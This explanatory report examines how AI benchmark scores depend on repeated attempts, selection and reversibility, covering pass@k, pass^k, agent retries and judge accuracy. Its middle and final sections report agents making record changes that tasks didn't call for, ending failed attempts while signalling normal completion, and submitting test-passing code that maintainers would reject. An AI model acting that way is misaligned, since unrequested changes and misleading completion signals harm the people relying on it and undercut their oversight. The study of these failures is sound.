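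Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the number of questions, the number of repeats and the scoring method for each test in its index. That list and the company's cost and time figures give readers much of what they need to compare two models, except for the human side.

Developers' headline scores are harder to classify. OpenAI opened its announcement of GPT-6 Astra with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, without giving the number of attempts beside them. The number of attempts matters even for scores this high. A user can expect a right answer almost every time if 98% is an average of single attempts, but the chance on one attempt could be much lower if it is a pass@10 score.

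By November, OpenAI was reporting costs alongside its scores. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives the company's figures for Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. In those figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also pointed out that Fable's leaderboard result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model.

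A fallback, a second model that takes over some requests, raises much the same problem as parallel reasoning, because the score measures a system rather than a single model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. Artificial Analysis lists the version of Fable it tested as "Default Fallback", so readers can at least see that a second model may have produced some of the answers. Leaving out the tasks that the fallback answered makes the result a better measure of Fable's own model but a worse measure of what customers get.

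Some reports now include error bars. Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench-Science, in which agents carry out scientific investigations on a computer, had a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, according to the software vendor Vellum. The benchmark's public leaderboard uses three trials per task. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and the earlier Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference far too large to be noise.

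The 9-point gain that OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra over GPT-6 Astra on the same test is less certain. If the two scores have similar, independent errors, the gain is only about one and a half times its standard error. The evidence for a gain is probably somewhat stronger than that, because both models were tested on the same tasks and some of the error cancels out.

### Right once and right every time

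Even an averaged single-attempt score may not show how consistently a model is right, which matters to users. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The researchers ran every model six times on every prompt and used those runs to estimate how often a model would be right once, right four times in a row on one prompt, and right in all 16 attempts at a family, with four attempts per prompt.

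| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | All 4 attempts at a prompt (pass^4) | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Average of these five | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

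The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one attempt and averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. If one success in 16 attempts at a family were enough for credit, all five would score 100%.

Repetition explains only a small part of the drop to 86%. Asking the same prompt four times instead of once lowers the average from 96.9% to 95.5%. Most of the rest comes from requiring correct answers to four different prompts. With one attempt at each, a model that is right 96.9% of the time would answer all four of a set of unrelated questions correctly only about 88% of the time. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one prompt only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family, so the variants behave almost like unrelated questions.

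GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are also very consistent. If every attempt had the same 97.8% chance of success, the model would get all 16 right in about 70% of families, well below the actual 92.4%. Instead, it is almost always right on most prompts and almost always wrong on a few, so retrying raises its score only from 97.8% (pass@1) to 97.9% (pass@4). Weaker models vary more from run to run. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 68.7% on one attempt, 83.6% when at least one of four attempts had to be right, and 52.6% when all four did.

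A small gap on single attempts can become a large one when every answer in a family has to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single attempt and by 29.4 points on whole families. Some of that gap comes from refusals, which the researchers count as failures. If they had counted refusals and cut-off answers as correct, Opus would have scored 67.4% on families instead of 63.0%.

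The researchers kept only prompts that had made at least one of several earlier models fail, so the 86% isn't an estimate of how reliable these models are on everyday requests. They also didn't give human raters the variants or ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so there is no human consistency figure to compare with the 86%. Individual raters, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the top models' single-attempt scores on the full set. Even the raters' score is somewhat inflated, since the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four raters got right.

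The exam results also partly answer a question that Becker and the co-author left open: where extra work stops helping. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following prompts, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision prompts. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, and longer reasoning seldom corrected them.

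## Why can an agent's actions often not be resampled?

A model can answer the same mathematics question a thousand times because answering doesn't change the question. Such a task is stateless, meaning that the prompt contains everything the model works from. An agent that handles customers' orders has a stateful task, because its changes to records remain after the attempt ends. If it cancels the wrong order, the next attempt starts with that order already cancelled.

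### Four conditions for repeated sampling

Drawing many samples and using only the best one depends on four conditions:

1. Every attempt starts from the same state.
2. Attempts don't interfere with one another.
3. Failed attempts do no harm in the outside world.
4. The system can choose among the attempts before it commits to one.

Evaluators deliberately create the conditions for resampling. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave every attempt at an office task its own fresh copy of the records, because pass@k becomes unreliable if two attempts share database rows or side effects. An agent working in a real account rarely has a separate copy for each attempt.

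| Task | Same start | No interference | Harmless failures | Choice before commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest answer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Code change in a sandbox | yes | yes | yes, if the code can't reach outside services | yes, until someone merges the change |
| Update to a shared company database | only with a copy | only with a copy | only with a copy or a reliable undo | only with a copy |
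| Sending an email or buying something | no | no | rarely | no |

A contest answer meets all four conditions, because a system can discard any number of drafts before it submits one.

Software can make code changes possible to resample with little overhead. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a file system that gives each attempt its own branch. A branch stores only the files that its attempt changes, so creating one takes about the same time regardless of the project's size. When one attempt succeeds, the system copies its changes back to the original in a single step.

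A shared database is harder to copy. It may hold millions of records under different access rules, and other people keep changing it while the agent works. Some databases offer branches too, but developers usually create a few and keep them for a long time, while a searching agent may need thousands that last only briefly. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that none of five database systems, including PostgreSQL, completed a test of simulated agent searches. Systems built for branching became 5 to 4,000 times slower at reading data, depending on the number of branches and simultaneous queries. Better databases could solve this engineering problem.

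Making a copy does not help with an email or a purchase, because these take effect outside any system that the agent's owner controls. If an agent sends a customer ten versions of an email, the customer receives all ten. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes software for coordinating several agents, classes external mail and payments as operations that nothing can reverse "at any cost". The software delays each such action until the agents ahead in the queue have finished, because their work could still make the action wrong.

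### Simulating actions instead of taking them

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of interference between attempts running in parallel on one live system. One attempt deletes a record that the others still need, and they fail as a result. Those failures can't be used to judge whether their plans were good.

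Their remedy is to let the agent plan against predictions. Reading a record doesn't change it, so any number of attempts can safely read the same live system at once. The method has four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting a record, but the system doesn't carry it out.
2. The same model, acting as a simulator, predicts what the live system would reply. It can make up to six read-only queries and run small programs on what it finds.
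3. The agent receives the predicted reply and proposes its next action, and so on until it has a complete candidate.
4. The simulator scores the predicted outcome of every candidate, and the system carries out only the one with the highest score.

The simulator chooses each query after seeing the results of the previous ones. This helps when a customer's record names an account, the account points to a policy, and the policy contains an exception. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, GPT-5.4's score with 16 candidates fell by 5 points on the easiest tasks and 16 points on the hardest when the researchers made it list all its queries in advance.

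The selection does not use an answer key. The benchmark grades only the candidate that the system carried out, so the results are best-of-16 scores, not pass@16. Across three models and eight groups of tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.2% with one candidate to 67.0% with 16. The tasks came from AppWorld, the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and OfficeBench, which covers documents, spreadsheets and email.

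That gain of almost 19 points overstates what a user would gain, because it is measured from a single candidate planned using only predictions of the system's replies. In practice, the alternative would be an ordinary attempt, in which the agent acts and sees the real replies. Li, Inan and colleagues also report the score for ordinary attempts for two of the models.

| Benchmark | Model | One ordinary attempt | One simulated candidate | Best of 16 simulated candidates |
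|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 52.4% | 78.7% |
| τ-bench | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 67.7% | 64.0% | 78.7% |
| AppWorld | GPT-5.4 | 72.0% | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 33.2% | 24.6% | 45.3% |
| OfficeBench | GPT-5.4 | 47.7% | 44.3% | 52.7% |
| OfficeBench | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 52.3% | 46.7% | 61.7% |

In this table, using 16 simulated candidates adds about 16 points on average over using one, but fewer than 8 over one ordinary attempt. On AppWorld, GPT-5.4 did worse with 16 simulated candidates than with one ordinary attempt. It overtook the ordinary attempt, at 77.8%, only when the simulator made four predictions of every reply and combined them.

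The method's weak point is how accurately it predicts replies. When tested one step at a time, the smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, predicted replies correctly 82.2% of the time on OfficeBench but only 41.1% on AppWorld. Some errors do little damage. In one AppWorld task, the user asks how much money they have sent through a payment app this month. The simulator listed all 16 payments correctly, totaling $1,029, but in the wrong order. An older method, which predicts replies from a fixed summary of the system, reported that the user had sent nothing.

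In a live company, this approach would face two problems that the benchmarks mostly leave out. Another employee could change a record between the simulation and the real action, and a read-only query can find a customer's order but not what the customer will say next. The agent also has only one real attempt, because it can't return to the same starting point and try the runner-up if the chosen candidate fails.

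### What retrying is worth when failures do damage

An agent that can't try several plans in advance can still try again after a failure, unless the failure has ruined the task. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has probability d of doing damage that no later attempt can repair, such as sending a payment to the wrong person. Suppose also that the agent notices every failure and retries until it succeeds or does such damage.

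Each attempt can then end in one of three ways. It succeeds with chance p. It does lasting harm with chance (1 − p)d, and the task is lost. Or it fails harmlessly with chance (1 − p)(1 − d), which puts the agent back where it started. If S is the chance of eventual success, then

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S,

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

| Chance of success per attempt | d = 0 | d = 0.05 | d = 0.2 | d = 1 |
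|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 95% | 83% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 69% | 36% | 10% |

An agent whose failures are harmless will eventually succeed if it keeps trying, as with pass@k for a very large k. If every failure does lasting harm, retrying adds nothing and S equals pass@1. Between these extremes, damage lowers S the most on hard tasks, because the agent fails many times before it succeeds.

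Retrying also makes harm more likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5 and a failure does lasting harm with probability d = 0.2, a single attempt does lasting harm 10% of the time, and unlimited retries do so 17% of the time. An attempt is worth making only if the harm would be less than p / ((1 − p)d) times as bad as success would be good. That limit is 5 in this example, but only about 0.56 if p is 0.1.

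The formula assumes that p is the same for every task, but an agent may be unable to solve some tasks, as GPT-5 seemed to be with some FrontierMath problems. With d at 0.2, an agent that never gives up will eventually do lasting harm on every task it can't solve. Several failures in a row are evidence that the agent can't solve the task, and so a good reason to stop early and ask a person.

#### Failures that nobody notices

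An unnoticed failure ends the retries just as lasting harm does, because the agent reports success and stops. If a share u of failures go unnoticed, and these are no more or less harmful than the others, the formula becomes

S = p / (p + (1 − p)(d + u − du)).

If no failure is noticed, u is 1 and S equals p. The formula has the same form as the one for a selector that accepts some wrong answers. In both cases, success depends on the share of failures that end the search.

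That share can be large in office work. Li, Ko and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81%, the agent had changed some records and finished normally. In 67%, the last reply from its tools also contained no error message, so a user who relied on these signs would miss about two thirds of the failures. With u at 0.67, p at 0.5 and d at 0.2, the chance of eventual success is 58%, compared with 83% when the agent notices every failure. A u of 0.67 is probably too high for a well-run system, because some of the 12 models are much weaker than today's best and a careful company would check its database as well as the agent's messages.

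The same failures also suggest that d isn't close to zero, since in 43% of them the agent had made changes that the task didn't call for. Many such changes would be easy to reverse, so 43% is not an estimate of lasting harm.

The opposite mistake, taking a success for a failure, can be just as harmful, because a retry then repeats an action that has already worked. Duplicates are easy to miss. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a test of customer-service agents, an agent put a $15.50 purchase through twice. Its reply to the customer, its list of actions and their order all passed the checks. Only a check of the stored records caught the mistake, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

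### One chance to serve the customer

Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench for this setting in 2024. They thought that pass@k suited programming, where tests can pick out a working solution, but not customer service. They also left out methods in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and starts over, because real agents "only have one chance to serve the user".

For example, one of the benchmark's shop rules lets an agent exchange items from a delivered order only once, so the agent has to collect all the customer's requests first. In one conversation, the customer wanted to exchange two items, but GPT-4o exchanged one straight away and then could not exchange the other.

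They proposed pass^k instead. GPT-4o's pass^k score on the shop tasks fell from 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight. The airline tasks were harder, and GPT-4o succeeded on only 35.2% of single attempts.

Newer models do better, but many are still inconsistent. Banerjee and colleagues ran 16 systems three times on each of 555 CRM-Agent-Bench tasks. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5% and succeeded all three times on 78.2% of the tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues made 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, in areas such as insurance claims and hotel bookings.

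| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | Successful in all 20 attempts | Successful at least once in 20 (pass@20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 7.5% | 89.4% |

The middle column counts only tasks with 20 successes out of 20. The paper's pass^20 scores are somewhat higher for most models because its formula gives partial credit when a few attempts fail. A task with 19 successes counts as 0.36 of a task.

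Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra score almost the same on a single attempt. If a company could reset its records and recognise the right result, Kimi-K3 would be a much better choice, because it succeeds at least once on 94% of tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra. In live service, the company can do neither, so Kimi-K3 loses that advantage. GPT-6 Astra is far more predictable and always gets 231 tasks right, compared with 68 for Kimi-K3.

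Having only one chance is an argument against pass@k, but it doesn't by itself favour pass^k over pass@1. If a thousand customers make requests like those in the test, the expected number of failures depends only on pass@1. Pass^k is useful because consistent failures are easier to manage. A company that knows which requests its agent always gets wrong can send them to a person, but if the agent occasionally fails on every kind of request, the company can't safely leave any kind to it.

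### Drafts, undo and review

Much office work does allow second attempts. People write drafts, restore old versions of files and ask colleagues to check a document before it goes out, and an agent can do the same.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing. Some can be undone exactly, such as creating a file, which the agent can then delete. Others can only be remedied, such as sending an email, which the agent can follow with a correction, or buying a ticket, which it can cancel for a fee. The last class has no acceptable remedy and includes settled payments and deleting data that nobody has backed up.

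Even these classes depend on circumstances. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) examines whether an action has an inverse, who has the authority to restore the earlier state, what a remedy would cost and how long the option lasts. For example, a deleted file might be recoverable for 30 days, but only by an administrator. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with insuring agents, counts an action as a side effect if the agent can't reverse it alone within limits on time and cost set by contract.

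Preparation can make an otherwise irreversible action reversible. An agent that deletes a database can restore it only if it saved a copy first. Before acting, every tool in *CoAgent* saves whatever an undo would need. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots and rollback to remote services that lack them.

In the retry formula, these measures lower d, the chance of lasting harm. At a 50% success rate, cutting d from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the chance of eventual success from 83% to 95%. Human review lowers both d and u if the reviewer catches mistakes before they take effect.

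Undoing actions can also save work when the user's instructions change. Zhai and colleagues tested agents on tasks such as arranging travel, and had the user revise the request partway through. Their method reversed or remedied only the steps from the first conflict with the new request onwards. It matched the quality of starting from scratch and discarded about one fifteenth as many completed steps. The tools were simulated, and each came with a label for its class of action, which a real agent would often have to work out for itself.

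Such protections are still uncommon in research on agents that run for long periods. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and methods that undo effects on the outside world were even rarer. This is weak evidence about offices, where ordinary software has had undo and version histories for decades. But an agent that uses such software through a programming interface may not be able to undo its actions as a person can.

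Agents can also resample a decision just before they act on it. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for Web Agents* (2026) describes an agent that samples several candidates for its next action on a website, groups the matching ones and carries out one. Drawing the same number of extra samples at every step didn't consistently help, so the researchers had the agent draw more only when its candidates disagreed. Unlike a complete simulated attempt, this method doesn't show the agent where an action will lead.

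How much of a task an agent can repeat therefore depends partly on when it takes an irreversible step. An agent answering a complaint can write ten replies, compare them and show the best one to a manager, and all four conditions hold until it sends a reply. An agent negotiating by email has to send its first message early, and the other side's answer depends on that message.

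## How much do repeated attempts help agents when the environment can be reset?

A benchmark task that provides a fresh copy of the environment for every attempt is in principle as easy to repeat as an exam question, unlike an email negotiation, where an agent can't take back its first message. In practice, starting again often helps less than it does on exam questions.

The most direct comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models a fixed number of tokens per task and compared one long run with ten short ones.

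### One long run or ten short ones

The researchers tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. In three of the five main benchmarks, the model had tools and an environment that kept the model's changes during the run: SWE-Bench Pro (100 changes to real software projects), TerminalBench (86 command-line tasks) and 12 public FrontierMath problems, which the models worked on with a command line and Python.

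The other two benchmarks were stateless and had no tools. One used 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, none of them multiple-choice. The other used 100 hard medical conversations from HealthBench, and a model judge graded the responses against criteria written by doctors.

In each run, the model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if it kept submitting essentially the same one. In half of the runs, the model was told after each submission whether it was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other half, it was told only that its answer had been saved. In both conditions, the researchers credited the run if any submission was right. One run in this study can therefore contain many attempts as this report uses the term elsewhere, and even a single run's score depends on an oracle.

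| Benchmark | Tokens per task | First submission | Any submission in one long run | Any submission in ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | about 24% | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 10 million | about 36% | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | about 53% | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | about 55% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | about 56% | 62.5% | 65.3% |

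The scores are averages over the six models. The first-submission column is approximate because it is calculated as the score for one long run minus the average gain from resubmission.

Splitting the tokens among ten runs added 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 on HealthBench, but only 3 to 6 points on the benchmarks with tools. The gains from resubmitting within one run were much more even across benchmarks, and included about 14 points on the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Starting over in a new run added little beyond the gain from resubmitting.

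The likely reason is how much work a run needs before it can succeed. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs overtook a single run at a total of about 219,000 tokens, or 22,000 per run. On SWE-Bench Pro, they overtook it at between 23 and 30 million, or at least 2.3 million per run. Each new run has to read the code and set up its tests again, so ten agents with a tenth of the tokens each may run out before they finish. The persistent environment didn't prevent restarts, since every run had its own container.

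The benchmark results also don't divide by subject into mathematics and coding. Results on FrontierMath with tools resembled those on the software tasks, while Humanity's Last Exam, which includes a lot of mathematics, gained far more from separate runs. But the FrontierMath result is weak evidence by itself, because with 12 problems and six models, a gain of 2.8 points is two more successes out of 72.

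#### What the comparison leaves out

The ten runs were shorter than the single run, so the results don't measure what ten full attempts would add. When Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a full budget for every attempt on FrontierMath, eight attempts raised coverage by 14 points. The models and problems differ, but the contrast suggests that shortening the attempts removed much of the gain.

The single runs may not have used all their tokens either. On SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, more than 90% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model was repeating itself, not because it had run out of tokens. Ten runs together may therefore have used more tokens than one, even with the same limit.

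The HealthBench gain is probably too large. The researchers counted a conversation as solved if its score passed 0.38, and they checked the judge's scores against those of two stronger models. The judge's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.24 and were as often too high as too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out. They do in an average, but a conversation counts as solved if any of its ten runs passes, so an error that raises a score can add a success, while one that lowers a score often changes nothing. If the errors were independent, an answer that deserved 0.2 would pass about 23% of the time if graded once, and would pass at least once in ten gradings 92% of the time. The real effect is smaller because the errors clustered on particular conversations. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judge accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so mistaken acceptances can't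 explain the gain there.

In the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or last submission instead of crediting any correct one. The drop was especially large on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro scores didn't fall, because models tended to keep a correct solution once they had it. A small pilot suggested that using a model to select the submission could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

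#### Feedback and longer runs

Telling the model whether it was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The differences on the other three benchmarks were not statistically significant. A software agent can already run tests and read error messages, which may be why being told whether it was right helps less.

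Longer runs helped on a different set of benchmarks. Raising the token limit from 1 million, a common setting, to 10 million added about 12 points on FrontierMath. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million also added about 12 points. But on SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling a limit of 16 million added only 0.3 points. The researchers also reused results from 71 hacking challenges, on which all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

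Extra computing can still help when separate runs add little. On FrontierMath, the same number of tokens helped more in one long run than in several short ones, until the total was very large.

#### Smaller gains for newer models

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench.

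This trend is uncertain because it is based on only six models. The strongest correlation with release date was on TerminalBench, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The trend does fit the paper's finding that, on every benchmark in that analysis except HealthBench, newer models were more consistent on the tasks they could solve at all. A model that solves a task almost every time has little to gain from another run.

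### Choosing among software repairs

A developer who asks for ten repairs has to pick one without the hidden tests.

In *CodeMonkeys*, Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) built a system to address this problem. For each issue in SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten candidate edits, each with a test script. It ran each script and revised both the edit and the script for up to eight rounds. The researchers then compared ways of choosing from the same pool of edits.

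| How the system chose | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| At random | 45.8% |
| A model read the edits and chose | 52.0% |
| The edit that passed the most model-written tests | 53.0% |
| Tests picked the top three, then a model chose | 55.6% |
| The same, but the model could write new tests to separate the three | 57.4% |
| An oracle chose | 69.8% |

The improvement from 55.6% to 57.4% came from letting the selector model write a test on which the three edits behaved differently and look at the results, instead of just comparing the edits. Selection accounted for only 6% of the total cost of about $2,300, and most of the money went on writing the edits.

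Ehrlich and colleagues then added edits from the four best systems on the public leaderboard. This larger pool contained at least one correct edit for 80.8% of the issues, and their selector scored 66.2%. The best of the four systems scored 62.8% alone, so the selector gained only 3.4 of the 18 points that perfect selection would have added.

They also found that many short runs and fewer long ones gave similar coverage at similar cost, as long as each run had a few rounds to fix its mistakes. The final scores could still differ, because a single long run needs no selector, while a selector has more wrong edits to reject when the pool is large.

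Developers have published both kinds of score for the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over ten trials without parallel computing, and R&D World lists 82.0% with parallel computing. For the higher score, Anthropic generated several repairs, dropped those that broke the project's visible tests, and had a scoring model choose from the rest without using the hidden tests.

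The 4.8-point difference is 24 more repairs out of 500, or about a fifth of those that a single attempt got wrong. Comparing the 82% with another company's single-attempt score would have the same problem as xAI's Grok 3 chart.

### Ten attempts at using a computer

OSWorld tests agents on an ordinary desktop, with tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. The agents see screenshots and act by clicking and typing. One misplaced click can ruin an attempt, so results vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

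Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, ran an agent ten times on each of 361 tasks and had a model choose one run. With GPT-5, the success rate rose from 62.6% for an average run to 69.9% for the chosen one. With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, it rose from 49.8% to 60.2%.

Their main contribution was a way to make long runs comparable:

1. For each action, a model looks at the screen before and after and writes down what changed. For a click, it also gets a close-up of the area, because an agent often believes it has pressed a button when it has missed.
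2. These notes become a short account of the run, with the first and last screenshots attached.
3. A judge reads all ten accounts together and picks one, citing the differences between them.

Comparing the runs with each other made a large difference. When a judge instead scored each of GPT-5 Mini's ten runs separately and picked the highest-scoring one, the success rate was 50.4%, barely better than an average run. When the judge compared runs using only screenshots, the success rate was 56.0%, about four points lower than with the notes.

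GPT-5 attempted each of 361 OSWorld tasks ten times. On 159 tasks, some runs succeeded and others failed, so the judge's choice affected the score. The published accuracy figures imply that all ten runs succeeded on about 128 tasks and all ten failed on about 74. A perfect selector would therefore have scored about 80%, and the judge achieved a little over 40% of the possible gain from selection.

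The judge may be better than that, because OSWorld grades with scripts that often accept only one way of doing a task. The researchers inspected 35 tasks on which the script rejected the judge's choice, and found that only 12 of the choices were wrong. But they don't report a similar check of ordinary runs, some of which the scripts must also have wrongly rejected, so the corrected success rate of 76.3% can't be compared with the 62.6% for an average run.

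Mixing models raised coverage more reliably than it raised the final score. In the next table, the judge chose from four runs in total, split evenly among the models.

| Models that produced the four runs | Run chosen by the judge | At least one run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 | 68.4% | 80.5% |

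The mixture of all four models had the highest coverage, but it scored lower than Opus 4.5 alone. Each extra model solved a few new tasks but also added failed runs that the judge could mistake for successes. The best result, 72.6%, came from five runs each by GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, only a point more than the same pair reached with four runs.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that 72.6% is slightly above the 72.36% reported for people on OSWorld. But the system reached 72.6% by choosing from ten runs, so the score is weak evidence of whether one run of the agent is as good as a person. One run with GPT-5 cost 72 cents on average, so ten cost about $7 per task, not counting the cost of judging them.

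Their tests with limited budgets agree with those of McFadyen and colleagues. When the total number of actions was small, one agent did best, because several agents sharing those actions ran out before finishing. The largest gain, 6.4 points, came from ten agents sharing 1,000 actions. Selecting among just three runs also added 6.4 points on a Windows benchmark and 3.5 on an Android one.

All of these tests used virtual machines, which provide the identical starting states that an agent working directly on a user's desktop lacks.

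### How well models judge long runs

A selector can choose among a coding agent's attempts by running tests, and among a desktop agent's attempts by looking at the final screen. These checks help little with research agents, which search the web for many steps and then write a report, because a fluent report may rely on a source that the agent misread twenty steps earlier.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested whether models notice such mistakes. They took runs and reports by research agents and had a model introduce one error into each, such as a misread search result or missing evidence. People then checked the altered versions. A judge model was correct if it scored the original higher than the altered copy.

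The best overall scores by any judge were 45.7% for errors in reasoning, 54.5% for errors in using tools, and 47.5% for errors in the final report. The judges mostly failed to notice the error. Scores below 50% don't necessarily mean that they preferred the flawed version, because giving both versions the same score also counted as wrong.

Accuracy fell further when the judge picked the original from a group that included four to seven flawed versions, a setup closer to best-of-n. It fell most when the candidates were full records of the agent's work and less when they were finished reports. Selecting from the reports alone is easier, but it gives the selector no information about how the agent reached its conclusions.

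The test is harder than ordinary selection in one way, because the versions differ by a single small error. Separate runs of an agent usually differ much more, and some fail obviously. The results are therefore more relevant to choosing between several good runs, where the remaining mistakes are subtle.

With a list of criteria to score, GPT-5.4 detected 55.7% of the errors in the agents' reasoning when it scored single steps, but only 37.1% when it scored whole runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' accounts for OSWorld are similar, because the model examines one action at a time before the runs are compared. But some errors, such as a report gradually drifting off topic, were easier to find in the whole run.

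Another option is to choose among actions instead of whole runs. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) describes a system in which an agent proposes five versions of a tool call, such as a database lookup, and a reviewer picks one before the agent carries it out. On τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, GPT-4o averaged 48.7% without the reviewer and 47.3% to 53.8% with it, depending on the version of the selection method. Having the agent revise its call based on a reviewer's feedback worked at least as well on average, at 52.9% to 55.8%.

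Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that choosing step by step can commit a desktop agent to a difficult plan when a separate run might have found an easier one.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

When coverage is measured on software benchmarks, a repair counts as correct if it passes the hidden tests. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break anything else.

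For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for disagreement among reviewers.

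The allowance was large because the maintainers approved only 68% of the 47 changes METR showed them that were written by human developers and that the projects had already accepted. Measured against that standard, the agents' success rate was still about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. Some of the agents' rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written.

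An earlier and much smaller METR study, *Research Update*, found a wider gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its runs on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR staff reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none ready to use. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work each, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, a fault METR told the maintainers to ignore in the later study.

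Drawing more samples doesn't solve this if the change is chosen using only tests, as with any selector that accepts wrong answers. The selector also has to judge quality. None of these studies tested whether such a selector would find an acceptable change among ten.

METR doesn't present the rejections as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one chance to submit, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the code. Some of the rejected changes may have needed only a comment asking for shorter code that follows the project's style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so maintainers could reject a quite different share today.

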